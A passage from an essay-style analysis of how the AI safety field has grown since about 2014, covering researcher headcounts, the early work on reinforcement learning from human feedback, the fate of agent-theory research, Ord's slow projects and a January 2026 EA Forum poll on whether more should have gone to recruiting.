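The organisers expected to revise the rules, and the funder has changed them nearly thirty times, mostly to relax them. The thinking behind them has been harder to change. An organiser of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that much of the outlook dating from 1975 equated safety with keeping engineered organisms physically contained. That outlook is little help with crops and other organisms that people intend to release. A field that makes its rules early can plan to update them and still be left with the unstated assumptions behind them.

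### How fast AI safety has grown

AI safety is a more direct test because most of the advice was for that field. It was tiny when Ord wrote. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one. Some academics also worked on the problem.

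The most recent full count is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which adds up estimates for about 120 organisations. Each estimate is what McAleese calls an intuitive guess, made after he looked through the organisation's staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

| Date | Technical researchers | Governance, policy and other work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at most 30 | not counted | One participant's memory |
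| End of 2016 | about 11–14 | not counted | Four organisations, without academics |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | McAleese's earlier estimate |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | McAleese's later estimate |

The total grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, but part of the increase comes from counting more organisations. McAleese's model gives about 50 technical researchers for 2015, which he accepts is too high. The model assumes every organisation has always been as large as it is now, so it counts thirty safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010. The newest figures, though, may be too low. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years, and estimated that the true figure for 2025 could be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

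If the technical side grew twentyfold in ten years, from 30 people to 600, then with the square-root returns used earlier, crowding alone would make an hour of research in 2015 worth about 4.5 times as much as one in 2025. Ord suspected a tenfold loss from nearsightedness, and the earlier example had a sixfold loss. Either loss would outweigh the gain from less crowding, leaving an hour in 2015 worth between 45 and 75% of an hour in 2025. It would have been worth less if the newcomers mostly worked on new problems, as many of them seem to have done.

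The same figures give a rough range for the value of recruiting. One extra researcher in 2015 would have led to about 63 person-years of work by 2025 if people already in the field caused all of its growth, but only her own ten if outside events caused all of it. We can't test directly which is closer. McAleese's data show slow growth until about 2020 and fast growth afterwards, and the non-technical side sped up around 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. That points to a large outside influence, although the newcomers might have had nothing to join if a few people hadn't already built organisations.

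AI companies were growing too. A reader of McAleese's analysis noted that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and estimated that AI capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety research in McAleese's model. Safety research grew quickly by most standards, but it may still have shrunk relative to capabilities research.

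### Which early research did people use?

The best-known success is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used the approach to train ChatGPT. So at least one piece of early safety research proved relevant to the systems that companies later built.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also helped turn language models into popular products, and critics blame it for speeding up AI. Christiano's defence, that somebody else would soon have developed it, is plausible. But if he is right, the early work deserves less credit for safety too. If others would have found the method two years later, the early work brought forward both the safer behaviour and the commercial boom by two years, so its supporters should count only two years of the benefit as well as of the harm.

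The mathematical theory of ideal agents has had much less practical use so far. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, researchers began in about 2000 to use decision theory to reason about AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, and they identified many ways such agents could go wrong. MIRI specialised in this theory, and at the end of 2016 it employed at least half of the full-time researchers at the four organisations in the table. The AI systems that followed were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and nobody writes down a goal for them to maximise. In early 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time.

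Theorists could reply that future systems may behave more like ideal agents than today's do, or that AI will finish the work. Their research also seems to have done little to speed up AI, which counts in its favour. But it was a poor prediction of what safety researchers would need in the following decade. The three largest categories of technical work in McAleese's 2025 count are miscellaneous research (most of it experimental), the safety of large language models, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Large language models did not exist in 2014, so nobody could have studied their safety then.

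One success and one disappointment are too few to establish an average, and they were not equally early. The work on human feedback began shortly before the systems that used it and relied on methods that were already common, while the theory was older and more general. In this small sample, general research did not keep its relevance better than work on current techniques, as Gleave's estimates seemed to suggest it would.

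Early writing for a wider audience may have had more influence than either. In a submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Oxford credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with changing how the public understood AI risk. It also credits the book and related research at the Future of Humanity Institute with affecting companies' safety policies and making AI safety a priority for philanthropists. Universities claim as much credit as they can in these submissions because the results affect their funding, but the timing is consistent with Oxford's claim. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and began to give considerably more, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. If the book helped to bring in even one large funder a year earlier, that could easily outweigh a year of research by a dozen people.

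### Slow projects that paid off

In his 2026 essay, Ord defends projects that take years to have an effect. His examples from his own experience include Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation he started with MacAskill, and *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He nearly didn't write the book because he thought AGI might arrive too soon for it to matter. Many people working on the largest risks have since told him it inspired them, and he considers it one of the best things he has done.

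Ord's remaining example is AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. When Ord met Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Ord now counts hundreds of practitioners, whose advice many governments want. McAleese provides some independent evidence of this growth, having found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Some of these researchers had probably worked on similar questions for years and only adopted the label when it became popular.

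These cases show that a slow project can succeed, but not how often. Ord chose them because they had worked, and two of the three are his own. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 slow projects succeed, and that people are twenty times as likely to remember a success as a failure. About half of the projects they remember will then be successes, so a young researcher who asks older colleagues for examples would overestimate the success rate about tenfold.

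Authors have a similar problem in judging the effect of their books. The readers who thank Ord at conferences are the ones who changed careers, and he is unlikely to meet those who stopped reading after a chapter. Some of the grateful readers would have entered the field anyway after reading something else. Estimating the book's effect would require asking many people in the field what brought them there and what they would otherwise have done, and their answers to the second question would be partly guesswork.

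All three projects also depended on transformative AI not arriving too soon. If it had come in 2019, before *The Precipice* was published, the book would have been useless. That it didn't come is only weak evidence that writing the book was a wise gamble. Someone who starts a five-year book today faces different odds, and should judge them by current forecasts rather than by how Ord's book turned out.

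### The poll of January 2026

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett of the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, returned Ord's essay to the front of the site. He asked readers whether the community had divided its resources well since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and its own size and cohesion. In an attached poll, people could say how far they agreed that the community should have put more into its own growth during the past decade, even if that had meant less research.

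Three voters explained their answers. One leaned towards growth but hesitated to be very confident because the past decade had been so successful. This voter thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that people had several times diverted energy and money from programmes that were recruiting well. Another admired the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones, and suggested funding it in exchange for help with recruitment. The third said their answer depended largely on believing that people who expect dangerous AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. That is an opinion about the future, and it need not depend on how well the past decade's recruiting or research had gone.

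The poll also reached only people the community had recruited and kept. It missed those who would have joined if the community had spent more on growth, and those who had left because the community spent too little on research they cared about.

The answer depends partly on when one stops counting. Suppose AI safety began with 30 people in 2015, all doing research, and grew by 35% a year to about 600 in 2025. If a third of the field had instead recruited full-time, and this had raised growth to 40% a year, the field would have reached about 870 people by 2025 but done about 250 fewer person-years of research. If everyone then returned to research and neither field grew any further, the larger one would make up the difference in about eleven months. The extra recruiting would therefore be regrettable if the decisive period was before 2025, but if that period is still to come, more recruiting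 would have been better. If the recruiters had raised growth by only one percentage point, the field would have gained about 50 people, lost more than 500 person-years of research, and needed over a decade to catch up.
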